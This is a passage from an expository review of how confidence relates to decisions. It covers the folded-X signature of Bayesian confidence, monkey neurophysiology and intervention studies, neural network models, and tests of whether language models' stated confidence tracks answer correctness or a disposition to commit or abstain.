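The test can still fail in simple tasks, even though the confidence signal being tested, the logit difference d, determines the model's answer. Suppose that raising the strength of the evidence from 1 to 2 also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.5. Accuracy improves from 84% to 91%, but the average |d| on errors also rises, from 0.53 to 0.70. This would happen in a model whose logits became more extreme in both directions as the pictures got easier. A fair test would specify in advance which tasks have a clear enough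 measure of evidence for a missing pattern to count as a failure, and would then count it as one.

### Good confidence signals that fail

A system can also fail the test because it has reliable information about how easy each trial is. Rausch and Zehetleitner point out that the standard derivation assumes the system has none. If it has enough, its confidence should rise with the strength of the evidence on both correct answers and errors.

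The earlier example shows why. Suppose the observer can tell how strong the evidence is on each trial, but not which answer it favours. The probability of being correct is then

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2s|d|))

At a strength of 0, confidence is always 0.5. At a strength of 1, an error of average size has a decision variable of |d| = 0.53 and a confidence of 0.74. At a strength of 2, |d| falls to 0.37, but confidence rises to 0.81 because the observer knows that the evidence on this trial is good and should trust it more. Confidence on errors therefore rises with strength, even though the observer computes the correct probability at every strength.

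Adler and Ma (2018), in *Limitations of proposed signatures of Bayesian confidence*, also conclude that the folded X is not a necessary condition for Bayesian confidence, meaning confidence that depends on the calculated probability of being correct. They found hidden assumptions in the proofs, some of which concern whether the categories overlap. Suppose an observer has to guess from height alone whether an adult is a man or a woman. Someone 190 cm tall is very probably a man, so the observer should be confident in that answer and will sometimes be wrong. The error occurs because the evidence favours the wrong answer, not because noise caused a near miss, and at 195 cm the evidence would favour the wrong answer more strongly. This problem does not arise in Kumaran and colleagues' visual tasks, because each stimulus lies on one side of a fixed boundary.

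Human experiments have produced both patterns. *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (Xue, Fung and Rahnev, 2026) attributes much of the difference to how experimenters made the task harder. In the paper's first experiment, 55 people judged whether a striped patch was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from 45 degrees, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A patch at 44 degrees is as easy to see as one at 34 degrees, but it is harder to classify because it is closer to the boundary. Lowering the contrast makes the tilt itself harder to see, which reduces the reliability of the stimulus. The experiment included every combination of three levels of tilt and three levels of contrast.

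Moving the tilt further from the boundary produced the folded X, with each step raising confidence by 0.14 points on correct answers and lowering it by 0.05 on errors. Increasing the contrast raised confidence on both, by 0.25 points per step on correct answers and 0.15 on errors. A second experiment, with moving dots and 17 people, found effects in the same directions, but neither of its slopes for errors was statistically significant.

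Xue and colleagues then trained 30 small artificial networks on the tilt task and used the size of each network's output as its confidence. The networks showed the folded X for both manipulations. When contrast rose, confidence on errors fell in 29 of the 30. The researchers infer that people use something that standard networks lack, most plausibly a separate impression of how clear the stimulus is. In an earlier experiment that supports this, the overall contrast of the image stayed constant, so people couldn't easily see how good the signal was, and changing the strength of the pattern produced a folded X. But when people in another study were told how hard each trial was, the folded X disappeared without clearly reversing, so visible clarity may not be the full explanation.

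Artificial networks may still be able to use clarity as a cue. In this comparison, the researchers defined confidence as the size of the output that made the decision, and never trained the networks to rate their confidence. A language model that states its confidence in a separate step might behave more like a person.

Blur reduces reliability, so a model that took account of it might show confidence on errors rising as scenes get clearer. The folded X could therefore be missing because the signal is more informed or because it is worse, and the slopes alone don't distinguish the two. The same caution applies to monkeys watching moving dots, because changing the share of dots that move together also changes reliability. Sanders and colleagues note that in one moving-dot experiment on people, confidence on errors fell with stronger motion for some participants and rose for others. They suspect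 this was because participants reported their confidence while the dots were still moving.

### Simple signals that pass

The folded X is not sufficient for Bayesian confidence either, as Adler and Ma also conclude. The first example in this derivation produced it from |d| without calculating any probability. Hangya and colleagues got it from an ordinary statistical test. They simulated drawing 20 measurements from each of two groups, guessed that the group with the higher average had the higher true mean, and used one minus the test's p-value as the confidence. This number rose with the true difference when the guess was right and fell when it was wrong. A p-value is not the probability that the guess is wrong, so finding the pattern doesn't show that a signal is a probability of being correct.

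The folded X also can't distinguish between ways of computing confidence in networks trained to imitate perception. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) compared seven ways of computing confidence from a network's outputs, including the gap between the top two options and the spread of probability across all of them. All seven produced the folded X, with confidence rising on correct answers and falling on errors as the evidence got stronger, although the fall on errors was sometimes tiny, such as from 3.01 to 3.00 on the confidence scale. The methods made different numerical predictions, so researchers could still compare how closely each fitted human ratings.

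Nor does the pattern reveal whether confidence comes from the decision itself or from a further process. Fleming and Daw find it in first-order and second-order models alike, and in an intermediate kind where the same running total keeps growing after the choice. In that intermediate model, the system judges its answer using

X_conf = X_act + X_new

where X_act is the decision variable at the time of the choice and X_new is a later sample of evidence. If the correct answer is "right" and the strength is 1, a typical error has X_act = −0.53 and the new sample averages +1, so the total is +0.47, which favours the answer that the system rejected. At a strength of 2, the total is −0.37 + 2 = +1.63, which favours it more strongly. Confidence on errors falls faster than in the first-order model, but in the same direction.

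When a language model's answer-logit difference passes this test, we learn that it varies around the evidence roughly as a noisy decision variable should. This is informative because many preference scores would not vary this way, but it is not evidence that the model separately evaluates its answers.

### Varying reliability separately from strength

A more demanding experiment can show whether the signal represents a probability or raw evidence. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018) argues that researchers must vary a stimulus's reliability as well as its value to find out whether people take their own uncertainty into account. It adds that the click and country tasks used by Sanders and colleagues could not determine whether confidence was Bayesian.

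Suppose the strengths are spread evenly over a wide range, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for clear images and 2 for noisy ones. A decision variable of 1 then corresponds to 84% accuracy for clear images but only 69% for noisy ones. If the signal is raw evidence, it will be 1 in both cases, so the same signal will go with lower accuracy when the image is noisy. A calibrated probability accounts for the noise, so any given value will go with the same accuracy for both kinds of image.

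To test a language model, researchers could keep the circle-size task and add several levels of visual noise to the circles, using every combination of size ratio and noise level. After confirming that the noise lowered the model's accuracy, they would compare accuracy across noise levels among trials with equal logit differences. If they apply temperature scaling, they should fit one constant to all the trials, because fitting a separate constant for each noise level would correct the mismatch they are looking for.

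Kumaran and colleagues leave this experiment for future work and acknowledge that their four tests can't distinguish a posterior probability from raw evidence. Even if the logit difference passed, a first-order process that combined the evidence with an estimate of its reliability could produce the same result. To find evidence for a separate evaluation, researchers would need cases where confidence and the strength of the answer diverge.

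## Whether confidence in parietal neurons is separate from the decision

Kiani and Shadlen's finding that the same LIP neurons carry the choice and the confidence is the main neural support for the first-order account. Other experiments seem to show that the two are separate, and much of the disagreement is about what "separate" means. Confidence could have its own neurons, which take no part in the choice. It could have its own readout, if later circuits combine the activity of the same neurons in one way to get the choice and in another to get the confidence. Or it could have its own information, reflecting something about the trial that the choice does not. Confidence can be separate in one of these senses but not another. For example, neurons that only copied the decision variable would be separate cells, but they would carry no additional information.

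### Changing the evidence in the visual cortex

Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) and the neighbouring area MST respond to visual motion. Each neuron fires most for one direction, and nearby neurons fire most for similar directions. These areas supply the evidence about the dots. Therefore, if choice and confidence both come from one running total of that evidence, interfering with MT should shift both by matching amounts.

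In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) tested this by passing a weak electric current into MT or MST while two monkeys did the dot task with a sure target. They stimulated 63 sites over 53,134 trials, half of them with the current on. The current did not affect which answer earned a drink, so a monkey that followed the artificial signal instead of the dots made an error.

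The monkeys opted out about equally often with and without the current, so they were not simply noticing something odd and opting out whenever it was on. The current acted like extra motion in the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The monkeys opted out less often when the dots moved in that direction and more often when they moved the other way. In the researchers' model, the current had the same effect as adding about 11 percentage points of motion. If the neurons preferred rightward motion, a display with 11% of its dots moving left would then have seemed to have no direction, and the monkey would have opted out most often there. Across sites, the shift in direction choices and the shift in opting out had a correlation of 0.87.

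The researchers also fitted the effect of the current using only the monkeys' bets, and the model then predicted their choices of direction. In this model, the current changed the evidence but not the rule for turning evidence into confidence. The monkeys therefore seem not to have allowed for the evidence being artificial.

The researchers also checked whether the monkeys were willing to opt out more often when they felt less confident. At eight sites, they raised the current about tenfold, which activated neurons with many different preferences and made the monkeys less accurate. The share of sure bets rose from 45% to 49%, so the bet could reflect a general loss of confidence.

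Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, tried the opposite intervention. They used a virus to make MT neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then suppressed small clusters with a red laser on half of the trials. Over 23 sessions with two monkeys, the laser reduced local activity by a third on average. When it reduced activity by more than about 45%, choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 percentage points of motion strength, and bets shifted by 2.9. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.4, so the two shifts could be equal or quite different.

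The effects weakened over tens of minutes within a session, and they largely disappeared on trials where the dots and the laser stayed on for more than 350 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that circuits downstream of MT adjusted how they used its signals. The trends were similar for choice and confidence, as we would expect if both depended on the same adjustment.

These interventions are good evidence that choice and confidence share sensory information. They are weaker evidence that both come from the same readout, because they change the sensory signal before it reaches either process. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, one sample of sensory evidence determines the action and a correlated sample determines the confidence. If a current in MT moved both samples by the same amount, choices and bets would shift together in that model too.

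### Elapsed time and the order of processing

Kiani and Shadlen's model of the monkeys used both the total evidence and the time it took to build up. The most direct support for the idea that time matters in its own right comes from people. In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) had six people judge whether dots were moving up or down and respond whenever they were ready. They answered with a single eye movement to one of two long bars, choosing the bar to show the direction and the position along it to show how certain they were.

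At any given motion strength, people were less certain of their slower answers, even when the same dots were replayed. Slower answers were also less accurate, so Kiani and colleagues needed a way to lengthen decisions without reducing accuracy. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the most recent frames backwards for 160 milliseconds, which roughly cancelled the evidence the person had just gathered. The five people who did this version took 223 milliseconds longer on average and were less certain of their answers, with no measurable change in accuracy. The researchers suggest that people use elapsed time as a cue to difficulty.

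This result rules out a narrow first-order account in which confidence depends only on the size of the decision variable, but it is consistent with Kiani and Shadlen's broader version, which includes time. Time can also explain why these people were more certain of their errors when the motion was stronger, contrary to the folded X. Stronger motion leads to faster decisions, and a fast decision feels more certain even when it is wrong.

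Confidence could also draw on evidence that arrives after the choice. In a serial model, a monkey might settle on "right" after half a second and then use evidence from the next fifth of a second only to judge that choice. In a parallel model, each new piece of evidence updates the choice and the confidence together. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch trained monkeys to report choice and confidence with a single eye movement on every trial. A parallel model fitted the monkeys' behaviour well, but the serial model did not. In LIP, choice and confidence signals varied together across the population and updated with almost no delay between them.

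Separate processes could compute choice and confidence at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that the two share a readout. The task may also have encouraged parallel processing, since the monkey needed to know how confident it was by the time it moved its eyes. A single combined report can't show whether the monkey changed its mind after choosing.

### Reading correctness from LIP neurons

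Kiani and Shadlen recorded LIP neurons one at a time. Zylberberg and Shadlen had access to recordings of 54 to 203 neurons at once, from eight sessions with two monkeys. These monkeys looked at the left or right target as soon as they had decided, with no sure target. The researchers selected neurons with one of the targets in their response fields and counted each neuron's spikes from 150 to 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. They then fitted weights to predict whether the choice was correct:

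log odds of being correct = β₀ + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the standardised spike counts of the neurons. They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the trials and tested them on the rest, rotating until they had tested every trial.

The prediction separated correct choices from errors with an AUROC of 0.72. Gaze might also differ slightly when a monkey is about to make an error, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only eye position before and after the movement, and got an AUROC of 0.57. The neurons therefore carried information about correctness that small differences in gaze could not explain.

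The result was surprising because the average activity of these neurons reaches about the same level before a choice of the target in their response fields, whether the choice is easy or hard. Averaging hides differences between the neurons, which Zylberberg and Shadlen sorted into three groups. One group fired more when the motion was strong and the choice was fast, another fired more the longer the decision had taken, and the third reached a similar level regardless of motion strength or decision time.

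For example, two hypothetical neurons, A and B, could both fire more before a choice of the left target, while A also responds to motion strength and B to elapsed time.

| Trial | Spikes from A | Spikes from B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left choice, strong motion, fast | 30 | 20 | 50 | +10 |
| Left choice, weak motion, slow | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| Right choice | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

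The sum gives the choice but is the same for the easy and the hard left choice. The difference distinguishes the two, so a circuit that already encoded the choice as "left" could use the difference as a measure of confidence.

The real neurons behaved similarly. The average activity of the group that tracked motion strength and the average activity of the group that tracked time together predicted correctness on each trial as well as all the neurons did. The weights that best predicted the choice gave an AUROC of 0.96 for left against right, but only 0.57 for correct against wrong. Their similarity to the weights that best predicted correctness averaged 0.25, where 1 means the two sets point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The neurons' properties varied continuously, so Zylberberg and Shadlen don't conclude that the two groups are different types of cell. They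 think all of the neurons contribute to the choice. If so, confidence needs a separate readout of the same neurons.

The neurons carried more information about whether the choice was correct when the monkey chose their target than when it chose the other one. This also counts against the kind of two-tally model that Kepecs and colleagues used for their rats, in which confidence depends on how far behind the losing tally is. Under that model, neurons for the losing side should carry more information.

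Other results fit the idea that this is a confidence signal. Information about whether the choice was correct appeared 0.187 seconds after the motion began, not significantly later than information about the choice itself, which appeared at 0.165 seconds. In older recordings, where one direction was correct on 80% of trials in a block, the decoded signal was higher when the monkey chose the likelier direction, just as people are more confident when they choose the likelier option.

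However, the monkeys never reported their confidence. The decoder shows that the information was available in a form that other circuits could easily use, but the monkeys may not have used it. Every correct choice also earned a reward, so the signal could reflect expected reward instead of confidence.

The decoded signal also rose with motion strength on errors, as do the ratings of people doing a similar task. A folded X requires the signal to fall on errors as motion gets stronger, so using it as a criterion would rule out this signal even though it resembles human confidence in other ways. Because of the rise, some of the AUROC of 0.72 may come from how hard the trial was. Elapsed time can't explain all of the AUROC, because the signal was higher for correct choices than for errors even among trials with the same reaction time.

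*Evidence or Confidence* suggests that LIP activity could represent confidence from the start, rather than a raw total of evidence. In an earlier experiment, LIP neurons fired less before the motion began when there were four possible answers than when there were two. A total of the evidence should start at zero in both cases, whereas the chance of being correct starts at 25% with four answers and 50% with two. The lower starting rate therefore fits confidence better, but competition among four possible eye movements could also explain it.

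### Affecting confidence without affecting the choice

The evidence for the second-order account comes from areas outside LIP. Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012), in *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, recorded from two monkeys that made a decision and then bet on it in a separate step. A target flashed at one of four places, and masks covered all four 17 to 67 milliseconds later. The monkey looked where it thought the target had been and then, without feedback, chose a high or low bet. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes the payoffs. A high bet earned the largest reward if the decision was correct. If it was wrong, the monkey got nothing and had to wait five seconds. A low bet always earned a small reward.

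The monkeys' bets matched their decisions better than chance even among trials with the same masking delay, so they weren't just betting high on easy trials. To find neurons that linked the decision to the bet, the researchers took only correct decisions and compared neurons' firing before high bets with their firing before low bets, in the interval after the decision but before the betting targets appeared. In the supplementary eye field, a frontal area involved in controlling eye movements, 20 of 133 neurons fired differently in the two cases, when chance alone would produce about 6. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 4 of 112 did, no more than chance, and in the frontal eye field none of 87 did. *Segregated Co-activation Patterns in the Emergence of Decision Confidence During Visual Perception* later linked the supplementary eye fields to confidence in people too.

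These neurons may hold confidence between a decision and a bet, but they need not compute it from new information. A cell that kept a copy of the decision variable or signalled the expected reward would also fire differently before high and low bets.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence than recordings. Komura and colleagues (2013) silenced the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with close links to the visual cortex. The monkeys then opted out more often but categorised moving dots as well as before. The pulvinar therefore seems to affect confidence without being needed for the choice, although a monkey can also opt out more often because it has become more cautious, while still telling its right answers from its wrong ones just as well.

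Odegaard and colleagues (2018) looked for a decision area that did not follow confidence. They recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct eye movements, while monkeys judged displays with equal accuracy but different confidence. Collicular activity predicted the monkeys' choices about equally well in the high- and low-confidence conditions, so it appeared to reflect the decision but not the difference in confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen nevertheless list the colliculus among the areas with confidence signals. The two descriptions are compatible if collicular activity follows the objective chance of being right, which was the same in both conditions, rather than the confidence the monkeys showed.

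Some of the clearest evidence that confidence can be separated from performance comes from studies of memory. In two experiments (2017 and 2018), Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily silenced parts of the monkey prefrontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging whether their memory was correct, but their memory was unaffected. This is evidence against general confusion or poor motivation as the cause, since either should have harmed both.

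Cai and colleagues, whose monkeys showed their confidence by how long they waited, used a magnetic pulse to disrupt prefrontal area 46d in two monkeys. They measured the effect on metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′. d′ measures how well the animal tells the stimuli apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the animal's does. A ratio of 1 means the animal's confidence reflects all the information behind its choice.

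A pulse 100 milliseconds after the images appeared lowered this ratio in both monkeys without changing their accuracy, reaction times or average waits. After a sham pulse, the monkeys were more likely to have been right when they waited longer. The slope relating waiting time to the log odds of a correct answer was 0.149 in one monkey and 0.174 in the other, and the real pulse cut both slopes to almost zero. Waiting times also formed the folded X after the sham pulse but not after the real one.

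A pulse 100 milliseconds after the choice had no such effect. Cai and colleagues' results therefore separate confidence from accuracy, but they don't support a purely serial process, because the earlier pulse had its effect while the monkey was still judging the images. That timing agrees with the parallel updating that Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch found in LIP.

A newer experiment concerns confidence about a decision the monkey has not yet made. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) let monkeys choose which of two dot problems to attempt. One varied in difficulty but always rewarded a correct answer. The other was easy but earned a reward only some of the time, and the number of dots indicated the probability of reward. The chosen dots then rotated by 90 degrees before the monkey reported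 their direction, so it could not work out the answer in advance.

The monkeys did better on the problem of varying difficulty when they had given up good odds to attempt it than when they had given up poor odds, even at the same motion strength, so they seem to have judged how well they would do on that trial. The researchers then used ultrasound to disrupt two prefrontal areas in three of the monkeys. Disrupting area 45a interfered with the influence of the monkeys' likely performance on their choice of problem, while disrupting area 47/12o weakened the influence of the reward odds. Neither disruption changed how accurately the monkeys judged the dots afterwards.

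This is a double dissociation, because each disruption impaired one ability and left the other largely intact. It shows that predicting one's own performance differs from estimating the odds of a reward, which most confidence experiments cannot establish. But it isn't a double dissociation between confidence and perception, because neither disruption harmed perception. The monkeys also judged the dots later in the trial, so the result is weaker evidence about whether confidence in a choice comes from the signal that produced the choice.

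### How one decision variable can produce a dissociation

If disrupting an area impairs confidence judgments but not choices, the area must contribute something to confidence that the choice doesn't need. This could be a separate evaluation of the decision, or simply an accurate copy of the decision variable, kept until confidence is judged.

In the earlier example, the evidence has a strength of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the choice is right 84% of the time. If confidence is the decision variable's distance from zero, it separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80. If the circuit that reads confidence instead receives a copy of the variable with extra noise, which has a standard deviation of 2, and bases confidence on how strongly that copy favours the chosen answer, the AUROC falls to about 0.60, but accuracy doesn't change. A magnetic pulse that added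 this noise would lower metacognitive efficiency without affecting the choice, even though confidence would still come from a single decision variable.

Decay of the decision variable can produce the same pattern as the pulvinar result, with more opt-outs but unchanged choices. Suppose a monkey opts out whenever the variable is within 0.5 of zero, which happens on 24% of trials. If the variable has shrunk to half its size by the time of the bet, the monkey opts out on 48% of trials. Its choices stay the same because they depend only on the variable's sign, which halving doesn't change.

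Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, found similar effects in artificial networks. They trained networks to classify images and to predict whether each classification was correct, with separate outputs for the answer and the confidence. In networks that chose between two kinds of image, two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variation in activity just before the outputs. One dimension predicted the answer, and the other was close to the absolute value of the first. The networks therefore learned to use essentially one decision variable for both the answer and the confidence.

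Adding noise at this stage lowered meta-d′ more than d′, as magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex had done in people. When activity in the first layer was reduced to a hundredth of its normal level, the networks could still classify images fairly well, but their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right. Webb and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond to things they say they cannot see.

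The networks also reproduced the kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy that Odegaard and colleagues had used in monkeys. When an image had both a stronger signal and more noise, accuracy stayed the same but confidence rose. This bias was about five times as large as usual in networks trained on images with varying contrast and constant noise, and it reversed in networks trained with constant contrast and varying noise. Confidence that looks irrational in an experiment can therefore be a sensible response to what the system has usually encountered. In *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) also look for the explanation within decision circuits.

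These models don't explain away the colliculus result. In the networks, the size of the decision variable showed the same bias as the confidence output. If the colliculus held the variable that both choice and confidence depend on, its activity should have differed between the two conditions, but Odegaard and colleagues found no difference. A defender of the first-order account can reply that the shared variable is elsewhere, such as in LIP, but would then need to record it there under the same conditions.

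Since a network can imitate these results, a selective loss of confidence isn't enough on its own to decide between the two accounts, though the brain may work differently from the network. The networks are also less unified than the phrase "one decision variable" implies. Their confidence output has its own weights, so they have separate readouts of the same information, much as Zylberberg and Shadlen propose for LIP.

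### Which kind of separation the evidence supports

The evidence for separate neurons is good, at least for some stages of the process. The pulvinar and prefrontal interventions are hard to explain if every neuron needed for confidence is also needed for the choice. The evidence for a separate readout is also fairly good, though in LIP it comes from a decoder rather than from the monkeys' behavior. Separate neurons and a separate readout are both compatible with a first-order account that allows for later processing of the decision variable.

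The first-order account would face a greater challenge if confidence used information that the choice did not, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Elapsed time is the best candidate, because it changed people's certainty without changing their accuracy. But elapsed time comes from the decision process itself, and some LIP neurons track it, so counting it as separate information makes the first-order account easy to refute and the second-order account less interesting. The case would be stronger if confidence used evidence that the choice had missed, so that the animal could tell it had probably just made an error. None of the interventions in monkeys clearly shows this.

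One way to look for a separate confidence process would be to disturb the decision after the visual cortex has registered the motion. Suppose the dots moved right but the disturbance made the monkey choose left. If confidence is read from the disturbed decision variable, the monkey could be confident in its error, but a separate process with its own access to the visual evidence should make it doubt its choice. Stimulating MT cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it changes the evidence for both the decision and the separate process.

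However, LIP may not be the right place to intervene. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes that in some experiments, silencing LIP did not affect how accurately monkeys judged motion, so its decision signals might be feedback from other areas. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* argues against that view, based on recordings from two monkeys in which the activity of 207 LIP neurons followed the accumulated evidence. If the feedback explanation is right, finding choice and confidence signals in the same LIP neurons would show that both reach LIP, but not that the brain computes them together.

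## Testing whether a model's confidence is more than the strength of its answer

In the monkey experiments, the strongest challenge to the first-order account would be confidence that used information the monkey had not used in its choice. This is easier to look for in a language model, because researchers can measure the strength of an answer directly and collect a second signal, such as verbal confidence, about the same answer. If the two signals differ, researchers still have to test whether the difference is related to whether the answer is correct.

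### Subtracting the strength of the answer

1. Have the model answer a set of multiple-choice questions, and record the calibrated probability of each chosen answer as its strength.
2. In a separate pass, collect the second signal about the same answers, without mentioning any later decision.
3. In another pass, let the model either commit to each answer or withhold it.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the second signal from answer strength, and keep what the line fails to explain:

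 second signal = α + β × answer strength + remainder

5. Measure how well the remainder predicts correctness, and how well it predicts withholding. Then swap the two signals and repeat.
6. If the model's files are available, change each signal inside the model separately and see what happens to its behaviour.

Suppose the fitted line is 0.5 + 0.4 × answer strength. For an answer with a strength of 0.5, the line predicts a stated confidence of 0.70, so a stated confidence of 0.85 leaves a remainder of +0.15. For an answer with a strength of 0.9, the line predicts 0.86, so a stated confidence of 0.75 leaves a remainder of −0.11. The second answer has the lower remainder even though the evidence for it is stronger.

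| What the remainder predicts | Likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correctness nor behaviour | The second signal is a noisy copy of answer strength | Ratings that hardly vary |
| Correctness, with or without behaviour | The model evaluates its answer using further information | A poor measure of answer strength |
| Behaviour only | A disposition to commit to some answers and not others | An inaccurate estimate of correctness that also guides behaviour |

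If the remainder predicts correctness, users who see both the rating and the probability can catch more errors than users who see only the probability. If it predicts only behaviour, a high rating mostly indicates that the model will keep its answer.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran such a test on four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered up to 2,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, with four options each, and 500 science questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options.

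In a separate call, each model rated its answer on the ten-grade scale of verbal confidence, or as a number from 0 to 100. The model then saw the question and its answer again and chose either to show the answer to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice. The final prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and advised caution.

The calibrated probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the test. The ten-grade rating managed only 0.53 to 0.65. Yet the rating was much better at predicting whether the model would abstain. Kumaran measures the difference as

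gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for the ten-grade rating, with a median of +0.13, compared with a median of about +0.02 for the calibrated probability. A neutral prompt without the advice to be careful cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the rating still had a larger gap than the calibrated probability in all eight combinations of model and test.

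A rating can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it contains nothing unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.75. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.72, because many answers given at a confidence of 0.6 are right and some given at 0.9 are wrong. That gap of 0.28 is larger than any Kumaran found in the non-reasoning models.

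### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of how a model produces its rating. In both, the model abstains when an internal confidence value falls below a threshold. On the evidence-only account, that value reflects how strongly the evidence supports the answer, plus some noise. On the evidence-plus-commitment account, it also includes a component that is unrelated to correctness:

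evidence only: rating = z_T + noise

evidence plus commitment: rating = z_T + z_D

Here z_T is the evidence that the answer is true and z_D is the model's disposition to commit to it. Researchers can't observe z_T, so Kumaran uses the calibrated probability in its place and subtracts it from the rating. He predicts that the remainder will be noise if the rating reflects only evidence, but that if the rating also reflects disposition, the remainder will predict whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct.

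The table gives AUROC values for the ten-grade rating before and after the subtraction.

| Test | Model | Correctness, before | Correctness, after | Abstention, before | Abstention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
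| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder predicted abstention in every combination, with a median of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49. When Kumaran instead subtracted the rating from the calibrated probability, the new remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). This supports the evidence-plus-commitment account.

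Kumaran also draws on the values below 0.5, where a lower remainder went with a better chance of being right. He argues that further evidence of correctness could not produce this reversal. But the subtraction itself can produce it when a model gives many answers the same rating. In the earlier example, two answers both rated 1.0 would have remainders of 0.30 and 0.14, and the answer with stronger evidence would have the lower remainder.

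In an extreme case of this effect, Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers. Those ratings had an AUROC of 0.50 for correctness, but their remainder had an AUROC of 0.22, close to 1 minus the calibrated probability's 0.79. The ten-grade scale also produces many ties, so the values below 0.5 in the table are weak evidence of a real reversal.

The main finding doesn't depend on the reversal. Kumaran also entered all the signals into one regression, which avoids the problem of ties. The verbal ratings uniquely accounted for a median of only 2% of the explained variation in correctness. For abstention, the more useful of the two ratings uniquely accounted for a median of 34%.

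The choice between the two accounts is less secure. The evidence-only account predicts a useless remainder only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.7, but an irrelevant feature of the question lowers the model's estimate to 0.5, and both the rating and the decision to abstain depend on that estimate. The remainder will then predict abstention but not correctness, even though the model's estimate is just a poor estimate of correctness. The data show that ratings and decisions share a component that has little to do with correctness. Calling that component a disposition to commit is one interpretation, and Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate.

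### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment on four models that reason before answering: Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. He added two harder tests, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the second of which has no answer options. The rating predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median gap of +0.16.

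Answer strength is much harder to measure in these models because the answer probabilities become extreme by the end of the reasoning. Kumaran mostly measured the probabilities after 95% of the reasoning. But in four of the seven combinations of model and benchmark where he had them, they separated right from wrong answers less well than the confidence rating did. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the rating had an AUROC of 0.70 and the probability had 0.54.

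That result could mean that the rating drew on further information, or only that the probability was a bad measure of answer strength. After Kumaran controlled for both correctness and the calibrated probability, the rating kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. The link between ratings and behaviour therefore extends to reasoning models, but it is unresolved whether their ratings add information about correctness. Agreement across repeated runs might be a fairer measure of answer strength.

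### Where stated confidence forms

The behavioural results don't show whether a distinct part of the model's processing produces the confidence rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the model computes it. The model might evaluate its answer only when prompted for a rating, or it might do so automatically after answering and store the result.

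The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and intervened in several ways on its activations at the line break after the answer. The model's computation there uses only the tokens up to that point, so it cannot depend on the later request for a confidence rating.

First, they subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence trials from its average on high-confidence trials, and added the difference to the activations at the line break. This raised the ratings, and subtracting the difference lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to that token. The intervention had no effect at the token just after the line break.

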